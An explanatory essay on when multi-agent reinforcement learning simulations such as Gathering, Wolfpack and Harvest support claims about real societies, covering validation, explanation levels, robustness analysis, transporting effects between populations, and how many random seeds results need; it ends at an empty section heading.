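# When multi-agent reinforcement learning results justify claims about real societies

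## What does it mean for simulated learners to stand in for a society?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is an artificial intelligence technique in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its own reward while the others do the same. Engineers use MARL to coordinate warehouse robots and to train strong players of board games. Some social and cognitive scientists use it to see whether cooperation, conflict, norms or trade appear among agents in a small artificial world with fruit to harvest or goods to barter.

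A simulation of this kind has a target system, the real population that researchers hope to learn about, such as the fishers who share a lake or the trading programs in a future market. The agents' behavior is a fact about the simulation, and treating it as evidence about the target requires a separate argument. That argument has to start from how the agents came to behave as they did.

The line of work began in earnest at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, where Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two simple video games, Gathering and Wolfpack (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024), a review that shares an author with the 2017 paper, lists it among the first examples of the approach. The 2017 framework is still used in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal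 Q-Augmentation* (2026), which studies the same class of games with a view to eventually deploying cooperative agents.

### How the agents learn

In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples. The state of the environment includes the positions of both players and the apples on the map. Neither player sees the whole state. Each receives an observation, a coloured image of 16 by 21 squares, most of them ahead of it. It then picks one of eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam, or stand still. The two players' actions together determine the next state, and a player receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. A player hit twice by the beam disappears from the map for a set number of frames. A hit earns no reward, so firing benefits a player only by leaving it apples that the rival would otherwise have taken.

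An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The agents in Gathering start without a useful one. Each has its own neural network, which estimates how much reward will follow in the long run from each possible action, and which learns from a constantly refreshed store of recent experience by this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the current estimate for action a in situation s, r is the reward received, and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is taken over the next actions a′. The bracket measures how far off the old estimate was. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get. At 0.99, the paper's default, an apple 100 steps away is worth a little over a third of an apple now. The agent takes the action with the highest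 estimate, except for a share of random moves that let it explore. That share fell from 100% at the start of training to 10%.

Settings like these are hyperparameters, values that the researcher chooses for the learning algorithm and that the agent doesn't learn. Other examples are the size of the network and the size of the experience store.

When two agents learn in the same world, the environment each one faces keeps changing. If Red gets better at aiming, Blue may collect fewer apples even though it behaves exactly as before. The field calls this problem non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes it in general terms, noting that an agent's expected reward can change while the rules of the environment and the agent's own policy both stay fixed. The mathematical guarantees that a lone learner will settle on a good policy then no longer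 hold. This is a nuisance for engineers, but Leibo and colleagues call it a feature because people also live among others who are learning. Their agents handle it crudely, though, since each treats the other as part of the environment and does not reason about what the other is learning.

Chance also affects every run, for instance through the random moves. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and changing it repeats the experiment with different choices. Axtell and Farmer, in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, point out that the same starting conditions and the same seed always produce the same behaviour. They describe a single run as a "sufficiency theorem", a demonstration that these starting states and behaviours are enough to produce this outcome. One run can't show how general the outcome is, so modellers make many runs with different seeds.

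### What happened in Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues varied two features of the game Gathering: how quickly apples grow back, and how long a player stays away after being hit. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination and counted how often the agents fired. Agents fired more often if they had learned where apples were scarce or where a hit removed a rival for a long time.

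In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are within it. Raising either the radius or the bonus for a joint capture led to more joint captures. The wolves found two ways of cooperating. In one, they met first and then hunted together. In the other, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before closing in.

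The paper's title refers to social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. To test whether the two games are social dilemmas, the researchers labelled policies from the peaceful settings "cooperators" and policies from the harsh settings "defectors", matched them against each other, and averaged the rewards for each case: R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for a defector facing a cooperator, and S for that cooperator. The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and agents have a reason to defect, either greed (T greater than R) or fear (P greater than S). The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known case, has both greed and fear. Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, and Wolfpack contained Prisoner's Dilemmas as well as two milder types.

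A model that consists only of the payoff table would therefore treat the two games alike, but larger neural networks made the learning agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The paper's explanation is that the harder skill needs the larger network. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. This is the paper's strongest contribution, because the difference comes from how difficult each behaviour is to learn, which a payoff table does not represent.

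Less expectedly, agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to the future, defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival is an investment that brings no immediate return but more apples later. This finding does not necessarily apply to patience in general. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), a mathematical analysis of reinforcement learners in social dilemmas, derives conditions under which valuing the future moves self-interested agents towards cooperation. The direction of the effect depends on what the environment lets a patient agent invest in.

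Leibo and colleagues also draw conclusions that reach beyond these experiments. They write that Gathering "predicts" that conflict may emerge when resources are scarce and is less likely when they are plentiful. In the paper's last sentence they go further, concluding that effects that come from having to learn how to carry out a strategy "may be especially important for informed policy-making concerning such real-world social dilemmas". This claim is hedged, and the general point about difficulty is plausible. But the experiments contain no human players and no data from any real dispute over resources. They support the claim that such effects can happen, which is weaker than the claim that they will happen or that a particular measure would prevent them.

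### Hand-written rules and learned behaviour

Simulated societies are much older than MARL. In an agent-based model (ABM), many agents follow rules and interact, and the modeller studies the patterns they produce together. Traditionally, the modeller writes the rules by hand. Axtell and Farmer give the example of a firm that lowers its prices by 5% if its inventory exceeds a target.

The most famous case is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he first worked through by moving pawns on a chessboard. *Aging effects in Schelling segregation model* describes a version in which agents of two colours are placed on the board at random. An agent is unsatisfied if more than half of its eight nearest neighbours have the other colour, and unsatisfied agents move to a free place where they would be satisfied. The agents separate into blocks of one colour even when their preference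 for their own colour is very mild. Schelling specified exactly what each agent does, but not that the agents would segregate.

Such rules are weak because they stay the same when circumstances change. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) criticises economic models with fixed savings rates on the grounds that people notice patterns and adapt. With reinforcement learning, the modeller specifies a goal and the agents learn how to behave. Nobody programmed the agents in Gathering to fire when apples run short. The wolf that waits for its partner is a better example, since the designers could easily have failed to think of it. Learning thus adds unscripted behaviour in individuals as well as in the group.

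It doesn't remove the modeller's assumptions, however. They move into the rewards and the learning settings, where they are harder to spot. Sert, Bar-Yam and Morales (2020), in *Segregation dynamics with reinforcement learning and agent based modeling*, rebuilt Schelling's model with learning agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. In place of one rule about neighbours, their agents have a reward with six terms:

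- a segregation term, s − αd, where s and d are the numbers of similar and different agents in view and α is the agent's intolerance
- an "interdependence" reward of between 0 and 100 for an encounter with the other kind
- 0.1 for each step survived
- −1 for dying
- −1 for trying to enter a square that an agent of the same kind occupies
- −1 for staying still

They also list a dozen training parameters, among them a discount factor of 0.98 and a learning rate of 0.001.

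Some of the reward terms in Sert and colleagues' model are there to make the training work. Agents are penalised for staying still because they might otherwise not explore enough of the grid. In a model of where people live, though, this describes a world in which people are penalised for staying at home. The interdependence reward matters more, because the paper's headline finding is that segregation diminishes as this reward rises, and Sert and colleagues present the model as an aid to policy makers. In the code, an agent collects this reward by moving onto the square of an agent of the other kind. The mover also gains a longer life, and the agent that was there ceases to exist. Sert and colleagues acknowledge that this is hostile and suggest reading it as emigration from the neighbourhood. Even so, it is a strange basis for a conclusion about integration, and the word "interdependence"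 does not convey what happens in the model.

In *Policy-focused Agent-based Modeling using RL Behavioral Models*, Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues (2020) make the case for learned behaviour. The modeller decides what the agents can observe, what they can do and what they value, and the algorithm learns how they behave. One advantage is that the modeller needn't know how people reach their decisions. The main condition they state is that the modeller must know what real people value and be able to write it down as a reward, which is seldom easy.

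Their experiments reveal a further assumption about which other players a learner faces. In the minority game, players choose between two options each round, and those on the less popular side win. A single learner trained among 300 rule-following players learned to pick the winning side every time. When the researchers placed the same trained agent among new random draws of rule-followers, it did not always do so, because it had learned to play against one particular population.

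### Checking the program and checking the world

Modellers check a simulation in two ways. Verification means checking that the code does what the model description says. In Gathering, this would include confirming that a second hit removes a player for the stated number of frames. Validation means checking that the model corresponds to the target system well enough for a stated purpose. The purpose belongs in the definition. Iowa State University's *Empirical Validation and Verification*, a guide for agent-based modellers, cites the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and adds the question "useful for what?" Anzola (2023), in *The Theory-Practice Gap in the Evaluation of Agent-Based Social Simulations*, argues that these terms fit poorly with how modellers evaluate their work day to day. The distinction is still worth keeping because code that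 matches its description exactly can be a poor model of a real fishery.

The validation a simulation needs depends on its target, and MARL papers often have two. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a company article by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) about the Gathering experiments, discusses testing interventions in simulated systems of agents "both human and artificial". It lists the economy, traffic and the health of the planet as systems that such work might help to control.

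If the target is a human society, each agent stands in for a person, and someone has to argue for the resemblance. The two DeepMind texts argue for different resemblances. The article likens the agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational, self-interested person of economic theory. The paper describes the algorithm as a candidate theory of how animals form habits, and limits the model to whatever part of cooperation arises by habit. A habit learner that never reasons about its rival differs greatly from *homo economicus*, so evidence for one reading doesn't support the other. Within days, Morris (2017) objected to the economic version in the *Fortune* article *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, on the grounds that people are not all that consistently rational. Hertz and colleagues concede other mismatches. The agents learn gradually from a random start, whereas people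 learn quickly and bring evolution and a lifetime of experience to any new task. Experiments that put people into the same games can test how much these differences matter.

If the target is a population of AI agents, a simulated agent may itself be an example of the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) recounts a long dispute among philosophers over whether a simulation must share material or structure with its target. Here it can share both, because the same learning program can run in a test environment and in a market. But the Gathering agents, whose networks had two layers of 32 units, resemble very little that a company would deploy today. Morris also noted that designers need not build pure maximisers, and could give their machines guidelines that override the pursuit of reward.

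Applying the finding about network size to people requires treating the number of units in a network as a stand-in for human cognitive capacity, as Leibo and colleagues suggest one might. For machines, this step is unnecessary because the experiment varied network size directly, but we have to assume that somebody will train future agents on their own reward alone, in a setting where attacking a rival is harder to learn than leaving it in peace.

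## Which kinds of claim can a simulation result support?

Leibo and colleagues found that agents in Gathering fire more often where apples are scarce. A reader interested in a fishing village could base at least four claims on that result, and each needs different support.

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: this can happen | Scarcity can lead self-interested learners to attack each other, even if an attack earns nothing directly | Correct code and a run in which it happens |
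| Mechanism: this is why it happens | Fishers on this lake fight because they have learned that driving off a rival leaves more fish | Evidence that the same cause operates on the lake and that rival explanations fit less well |
| Prediction: this will happen | Fights will become more common next year | Correct forecasts of data that the modeller had not seen |
| Intervention: this change will have that effect | Restocking the lake will reduce the fighting | A mechanism that still holds after the change, and knowledge of how the fishers differ from the simulated agents |

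A simulation result that supports one kind of claim may not support another. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of a barometer, whose reading helps people forecast a storm but does not cause it. Moving the needle to "fair" would not prevent the storm, so a good predictor can be useless for planning an intervention. Conversely, historians can often explain a bank run that nobody could have forecast.

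### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Joshua Epstein made the classic argument that simulation can explain social patterns, with the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." In *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2006) asks how a population of differing individuals, interacting locally with nobody in charge, could have produced a regularity such as a norm or a stable price. To find out, the modeller places agents in a suitable environment, gives them simple rules, and sees whether the regularity appears.

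Economists often account for a pattern by proving that it is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Epstein grants that such a proof may explain why a pattern persists, but it does not explain how a population reached it. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, so proving that one of them is an equilibrium does not explain why a country ended up with it.

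The motto makes growing a pattern necessary for explaining how it arose, but not sufficient, as Epstein himself says. Rules that generate a pattern are a candidate explanation, and possibly a weak one. His example is Barnsley's fern, a mathematical procedure that draws a very good likeness of a black spleenwort. The procedure draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, eventually a piece of root, and then returns to the tip, which is not how any plant grows. It has what modellers call generative sufficiency, the ability to produce the target pattern, but we learn nothing about botany from it.

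Two different sets of rules may also generate the same pattern equally well, a problem known as equifinality. To choose between them, Epstein suggests testing the individual rules, perhaps in a psychology laboratory. He did not expect the problem to be pressing, because most of social science had no generative accounts at all and several competing ones would be "an embarrassment of riches".

In MARL, researchers can produce a pattern and still have to discover how it arises, because the algorithm finds the behaviour and they may not know at first what their agents have learned to do. The view that producing a pattern explains it was reasonable when modellers had to invent every rule.

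### Two ways to keep a commons alive

A simulated orchard shows why the difference matters. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied resources like fisheries and pastures, where it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the rest. Later researchers call the orchard game Harvest.

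Agents earn reward only by collecting apples. Apples grow back faster where other apples are still hanging nearby. At each step, the chance that an apple reappears on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

- no apples: 0
- one or two: 1%
- three or four: 5%
- more than four: 10%

A patch that the agents strip bare therefore stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the map resets. Each agent does best by picking quickly, but the group does best if everyone leaves some apples behind. Agents can also fire a time-out beam, which removes another agent from the game for 25 steps but doesn't directly change either agent's reward. The agents learn in the same way as those in Gathering, each with its own small network.

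Perolat and colleagues tracked the group with four measures. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking through a 1,000-step episode gives a value of about 500, and a rush that exhausts the orchard gives a much lower one. Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out. Efficiency is based on the total reward, and equality on how evenly that reward is distributed among the agents.

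Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, got better at finding apples and learned not to use the beam. The orchard stayed healthy. Then they became so good at picking apples that none were left halfway through an episode. At the low point, agents collected less than half of what they had when moving at random. The orchard recovered from about episode 1,500. Efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, while peace steadily declined.

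The agents had learned that shooting a rival leaves more apples for the shooter. They first did it when apples were scarce and later when apples were more plentiful. The orchard survived because the shooting kept part of the population in time-out, so fewer agents were picking and the apples had time to grow back.

Elsewhere in the experiments, agents did learn restraint when they could keep the benefit for themselves. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally without exhausting the apples. When only one of twelve agents had a beam, it usually took over a territory, drove the others out and kept the apples inside it healthy, while the other eleven stripped the rest of the map.

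Suppose two societies have identical records of apples picked over time. In the restraint society, everyone leaves the last apples in each patch. In the exclusion society, everyone picks as fast as possible and uses the beam to shoot whoever comes near. If a government bans the beam, the restraint society carries on as before, but the whole population of the exclusion society returns to the orchard at once and picks it bare, at least until the agents learn something new. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the apple records alone.

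Nobody tested this ban on a society already trained with the beam. Perolat and colleagues trained a separate population that never had a beam, and it ended with considerably lower sustainability and often ran out of apples. This supports the expected outcome of a ban but doesn't prove it, because agents that lose the beam start with different habits from agents that never had it. The researchers also mixed policies that used the beam with policies that did not. Beam users earned more in every mix, but the whole group collected the most when seven of its members did not use the beam. Banning the beam for only some agents might therefore help a society even if a complete ban would ruin it.

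A recent variant comes closer to a restraint society. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, gave each agent in Harvest a reputation that counts towards its reward. An agent loses reputation if others see it take one of the last two apples in view, and gains it by standing next to such an apple and leaving it. Firing the beam at an agent in good standing also lowers reputation. Over ten runs, these agents collected more than 110 apples each, against about 50 for agents without reputations, and they were also more peaceful. However, they still use the beam to punish agents with bad reputations, and it is unclear how well this society would cope if the beam were banned.

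The peace measure would distinguish the two imagined societies. Checking a model against several patterns together, which ecologists call pattern-oriented modelling, is a partial remedy for equifinality. It only helps if someone has recorded the pattern that distinguishes the possible explanations in the real population. Landing figures from a fishery, for example, may show that the fish stock has lasted without showing who was kept from fishing.

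Perolat and colleagues make different kinds of claim. They suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a commons, because their agents cannot bargain, build consensus, think about each other's thoughts or appeal to an official. This is a possibility claim, and the experiments support it for agents in this game. They also write that the patterns of success and failure yield insights that "appear readily applicable" to human behaviour, which is closer to a mechanism claim. To support it, they cite territories among lobster fishers and laboratory games in which people divided a similar resource into territories. These examples are evidence that people exclude each other from resources, but they do not show that people arrive at exclusion by trial and error, since fishers can also agree on boundaries by talking.

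### From "how possibly" to "how actually"

Philosophers of science call an account of how something could have come about a how-possibly explanation, and an account of how it did come about a how-actually explanation. Zhao and colleagues apply this distinction to simulations whose agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, though they intend it for agent-based models in general. They propose a scale with four levels and illustrate it with an imaginary simulation of a social media platform:

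- **Level 0** is a simulation without a defined target. Agents post and reply, and the researchers watch.
- **Level 1** adds a measurable target, for example opinions that cluster into camps over time, and the simulation reproduces it.
- **Level 2** adds a hypothesis, together with a statement of which parts of the simulation stand for which parts of the world. Here, users respond to posts they agree with, and the feed promotes posts that get responses.
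- **Level 3** adds evidence that could count against the hypothesis. The researchers might take starting opinions from a survey, copy a real platform's ranking rule and test whether weakening the feed's influence reduces the clustering.

Schelling's segregation model is at level 2 because it offers a mechanism, but its thresholds are not based on data. The Artificial Anasazi model is at level 3. It simulates the population of Long House Valley in Arizona between 800 and 1350, using harvests reconstructed from tree rings and soils, and household sizes and food needs from anthropological studies.

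Level 3 has no upper limit. Evidence gradually moves a how-possibly explanation towards a how-actually one, but Zhao and colleagues doubt that any simulation fully reaches a how-actually explanation. Confirming a mechanism raises new questions about how its parts work, and a failed test leaves it unclear which component was wrong.

The scale works better as a set of questions than as a grade. Two reviewers independently rated 15 published simulations with an early version, and their agreement was 0.207 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For some papers, one reviewer chose the highest level and the other chose the lowest. Revised instructions raised agreement about the simulated societies only to 0.255, and the team turned the scale into a checklist. Part of the problem was that many of the papers did not make clear what pattern the simulation was meant to explain.

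The reviewers also repeatedly found studies that confused evidence about agents with evidence about societies. One study, for instance, gave evidence that its agents wrote posts with realistic emotions and attitudes, and treated this as support for its account of how information spreads through a network. The same mistake is easy to make in MARL. If Harvest agents pick apples skilfully, this shows that the agents work, but it is not evidence that real commons recover as the simulated one did.

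For public policy, the difference between levels 1 and 2 matters most. Zhao and colleagues argue that without a plausible mechanism, we should trust a model only as far as we can check its output against observed outcomes. An untried policy has no observed outcomes, so anyone who uses a simulation to assess one is relying on a claim about causes, whether or not they say so.

### When is a model world credible?

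The economist Robert Sugden asks what justifies drawing conclusions about the world from such a model. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) notes that Schelling proved a theorem about checkerboards. If people came in two colours, lived on a grid and moved according to a certain rule, their city would segregate. The theorem does not establish anything about a real city such as Chicago.

Sugden identifies three ways to draw conclusions about the real world from such a result. Each starts from the finding that a factor F causes a regularity R in the model.

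- **Explanation:** F and R both occur in the world, so F probably causes R there too.
- **Prediction:** F occurs in the world, so R can be expected.
- **Abduction:** R occurs in the world, so F is probably at work.

None of these is a deduction. In Harvest, abduction would mean inferring from a fishery's survival that its fishers drive each other away. The restraint society shows why this is an error. Explanation is safer because it requires independent evidence that the fishers do drive each other away, but it can still fail, for example if the fish have lasted only because the boats are slow.

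Sugden compares inferring from a model to the real world with inferring from one real place to another. Someone who finds segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. An imaginary city can support the same kind of inference if it is credible, meaning that it could exist given what we know about how the world works. He likens this to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but behave as such people would. The model's assumptions should be consistent with each other and with what is known about causes, but they need not describe any actual place. A later paper, *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, compares this view with two alternatives. One is that models isolate what a single cause can do, and the other is that they explore concepts that may later lead to explanatory theories.

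The credibility test excludes some models. Sert and colleagues' version of Schelling's model fails it, because an agent who moves in on a neighbour of the other kind makes that neighbour vanish, which could not happen in a real city. But credibility depends on what we already believe, and two rival mechanisms can both be credible. Sugden reasons that because real and imaginary cities show the same segregation, it is at least credible that the causes are the same. Strong prejudice is also a credible cause, and it would produce much the same map. Sugden claims only that the model gives "some reason" to accept the mechanism, which is about right. Credibility is a good reason to investigate a mechanism, but not to choose it over another credible one.

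### Judging a model by its purpose

A model is always validated for a stated purpose, so researchers who use an existing model for a new purpose have to justify it again for that purpose. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask when a simulation is adequate for a given purpose, instead of how to use simulations.

When modellers state a simulation's purpose in advance, it is harder for them to answer later criticism by saying that the model was only exploratory. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and claimed that arms races and crisis bargaining were instances of it, so that advice to players might also serve national leaders. The philosophers Robert Northcott and Anna Alexandrova later observed that more than 16,000 articles on the Prisoner's Dilemma had appeared since 1960, and that it had largely failed to explain anything of interest to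 social scientists. Another critic, Eckhart Arnold, described how modellers responded to this kind of scrutiny by saying that their models had only ever been exploratory.

Writers often shift between two senses of "predict" without saying so. Any model predicts in the weak sense that it calculates an outcome from its settings, as Gathering does when it "predicts" conflict over scarce resources. To support a claim that a model predicts what happens in a real society, the modeller has to forecast data that were unknown at the time, preferably more than once, and state under what conditions and how accurately the model works. Testing on held-back existing data is a weaker check than it looks, because a modeller who sees a poor fit can adjust the model and try again. Neither Gathering nor Harvest has such a forecasting record.

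### Does agreement among models count as evidence?

Every model contains false assumptions, and a result may depend on one of them. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed that researchers check for this by building several models of the same thing, each with different simplifications. If all the models lead to the same result, it probably comes from what they have in common and not from the details of any one of them. This method is now called robustness analysis.

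Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not an observation of the world. If we knew that one of the models was true, we could conclude that any result they all share is true, but we usually don't know that. False models can agree because they share a false assumption, and models that one research community builds with the same tools are rarely independent.

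The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied in 2006 that robustness analysis establishes only a conditional statement: if a certain causal structure is present and nothing else interferes, a certain result will follow. In his example, many models of predators and prey imply that a poison harmful to both will leave the prey relatively more numerous. The models support the conditional, but finding out whether a particular lake or field has the required structure takes observation. Weisberg thus accepts the objection's main point, that evidence about the world has to come from the world. Sugden reaches a similar conclusion. He is confident that Schelling's result would survive on a board of triangles or hexagons, but adds that "it cannot be enough to stay in the world of models".

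Within those limits, varying a model is very useful, especially when the result changes. Perolat and colleagues let agents with equal abilities play on maps with different walls. When each region had a single entrance, an agent that learned early to guard one could take most of the apples, and inequality rose. With more entrances or no walls, the early learner had no such advantage. The inequality in the model therefore depends on the assumption that a region is easy to guard, which gives field researchers a reason to examine how easily people can defend a fishing ground.

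The orchard's recovery may be less robust. Wu rebuilt Harvest with ten agents, a smaller field of view and different code. The comparison agents had the beam but no reputations, and their sustainability fell steadily from about 480 to 260 without recovering, although training continued past the 5,000th episode. In the original experiments, recovery began around episode 1,500. The two versions differ in several ways, and it is unclear which difference matters. The original result still shows that recovery is possible, but a claim that groups generally learn their way out of a collapse needs to include the conditions under which they do so.

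Agreement between the two versions would also have left their shared assumptions untested. In both versions, the agents use the same family of learning algorithm and are rewarded for apples, and a depleted patch cannot recover. Changing the map or the number of agents does not change these assumptions.

### Carrying an effect from one population to another

An intervention claim raises a further difficulty. Even if a simulation has the mechanism right, its population may have a different make-up from the real one. The computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl worked out when an effect measured in one population can be carried over to another. In the simplest case, where the two differ only in their mix of types, their transport formula is:

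P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is a type of agent, and the asterisk marks the target population. The notation do(x) means that somebody imposes the measure x rather than just observing it. The researcher takes the simulation result for each type, weights it by that type's share in the target population, and sums over all types. The same weighting applies to the size of an effect.

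Suppose that a simulated society contains conditional cooperators, who contribute to a common project as long as others do, and free riders, who do not contribute. The researchers introduce a sanction for failing to contribute. It raises the cooperation rate of conditional cooperators by 30 percentage points and has no effect on free riders. If 90% of the simulated agents are conditional cooperators, the average effect is:

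0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 points

In a real society where only half the people are conditional cooperators, the formula gives:

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 points

A government that relied on the simulation's average would expect nearly twice the effect that it should expect.

The types could be whole fisheries rather than individuals. Some fisheries may last through restraint and others through exclusion. A ban on driving others away would do little in the first kind and could be disastrous in the second. Its effect on a region would depend on how many fisheries of each kind are there, which may not be clear from catch records alone.

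This calculation relies on the strong assumption that each simulated type responds to the measure as its human counterpart does, which the formula does not test. If the sanction annoys human conditional cooperators and raises their cooperation by only 10 points, the true average effect is 5 points, not 15. In MARL, nobody assigns the types in advance, so researchers must also sort trained agents by their behaviour and then argue that agents labelled "conditional cooperators" resemble the people given that label.

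The formula itself may also fail in social dilemmas, because it treats the 30 points as a fixed property of conditional cooperators, and these agents react to what others do. The simulation measured their response in a population with few free riders. Where half the population contributes nothing, they may respond less, and if the effect on them falls to 20 points, the population average falls to 10. Osoba and colleagues' minority-game player had a related problem when it faced a new draw of opponents.

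Researchers can address this second problem inside the simulation by retraining the agents with the target's mix of types. But retraining won't show whether a simulated conditional cooperator responds to a sanction as a human one does. To find that out, researchers have to impose the sanction on people and measure what they do.

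## How much of the result depends on random seeds and learning settings?

The results of every simulation described so far come from a limited number of training runs, at learning settings the researchers picked. Someone who reran the same code with new seeds or a slightly different learning rate might see a different society. Researchers who train single agents ran into this problem first and developed most of the methods for dealing with it.

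### What single-agent research found

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016. A value that low normally means that luck is a very unlikely explanation, but here luck was the only possible explanation. However, ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look lopsided, so a single example doesn't show how common the error is.

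Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs and counted these false positives. The tests were set to produce them 5% of the time. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, produced them about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which is more conservative, stayed closer to 5%.

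Small samples also miss real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm whose average scores over five runs were 3,523 and 4,905. Given how much the runs varied, a comparison with five seeds per version had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, and one with ten seeds had a 19% chance. They reran the comparison with ten seeds and found the difference. They recommend at least 20 runs to estimate the spread, because fewer runs tend to understate it.

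Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of runs to imitate published studies, most of which used three to ten. Estimating the median score reliably took 50 to 100 runs, which is impractical for most laboratories. They recommend publishing an interval of plausible values instead of a single number. They add that fixing the seeds in advance doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show what other seeds would have produced.

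These habits carried over into MARL research. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 on agents that share a goal. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty, and the number of training runs followed no clear standard.

### Present practice

Reporting has improved since then. According to a survey, *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), researchers now typically report the mean and standard deviation of 5 to 20 runs, although results remain sensitive to the learning settings. A checklist for students, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), sets a minimum of 10 seeds per configuration, or 30 if the effect is small.

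The number of seeds that a comparison needs follows from a standard formula:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here n is the number of runs in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the score across seeds, and Δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Halving Δ quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, calculates n for a measured σ of 0.05. Detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds per group, three points takes 44, and two points takes 99.

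Extra seeds can also overturn an answer that looked settled. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, compares intervals from 3 and from 20 seeds. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, retracts a claim from an earlier draft. The researchers had concluded from 0 successes in 14 that retraining could not fix a certain fault. When they repeated the same retraining with five seeds, the success rate ranged from 0.00 to 0.86.

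Simulations of cooperation often use few seeds. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compares three ways of governing a simulated population, with five seeds for each. The three ranked in the same order on every measure in all five seeds, which is decent evidence about the averages. But no comparison could have passed the corrected significance test, because the smallest p-value possible with five runs per group is 0.0079, and the correction for 15 comparisons required 0.0033.

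### Running each seed twice

Researchers comparing two public policies in a simulation can get a more precise comparison from the same number of runs by running every seed under both policies. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this on a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns how to tax them. The study examined whether inequality changes if the government may also pay a universal basic income, and ran each of 22 seeds once with the payment and once without.

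For n pairs, the variance of the estimated effect is:

paired variance = unpaired variance − (2/n) × covariance

The covariance is positive if seeds that produce good outcomes under one policy also tend to do so under the other. Subtracting one outcome from the other then removes much of the variation due to the seed. If the outcomes under both policies have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, pairing runs by seed improves precision as much as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ), which is ten when ρ is 0.9. In Sharma's economy, the correlations were between 0.68 and 0.99.

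When the government pursued both output and equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired interval for the reduction was 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the same 44 runs as unrelated gave an interval from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018, which is too wide to tell whether basic income lowered or raised inequality.

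Pairing is worse than using separate seeds if the paired results are negatively correlated, and it helps little if the two versions of the simulation use their random numbers for different things. Sharma suspects that the correlations are high because the seed pushes learning towards one of a few tax regimes, and basic income then only adjusts that regime. If so, the 22 pairs give a precise estimate of the adjustment but still only 22 samples of the regimes. Sharma makes no claim about basic income in real economies.

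### When the average describes no society

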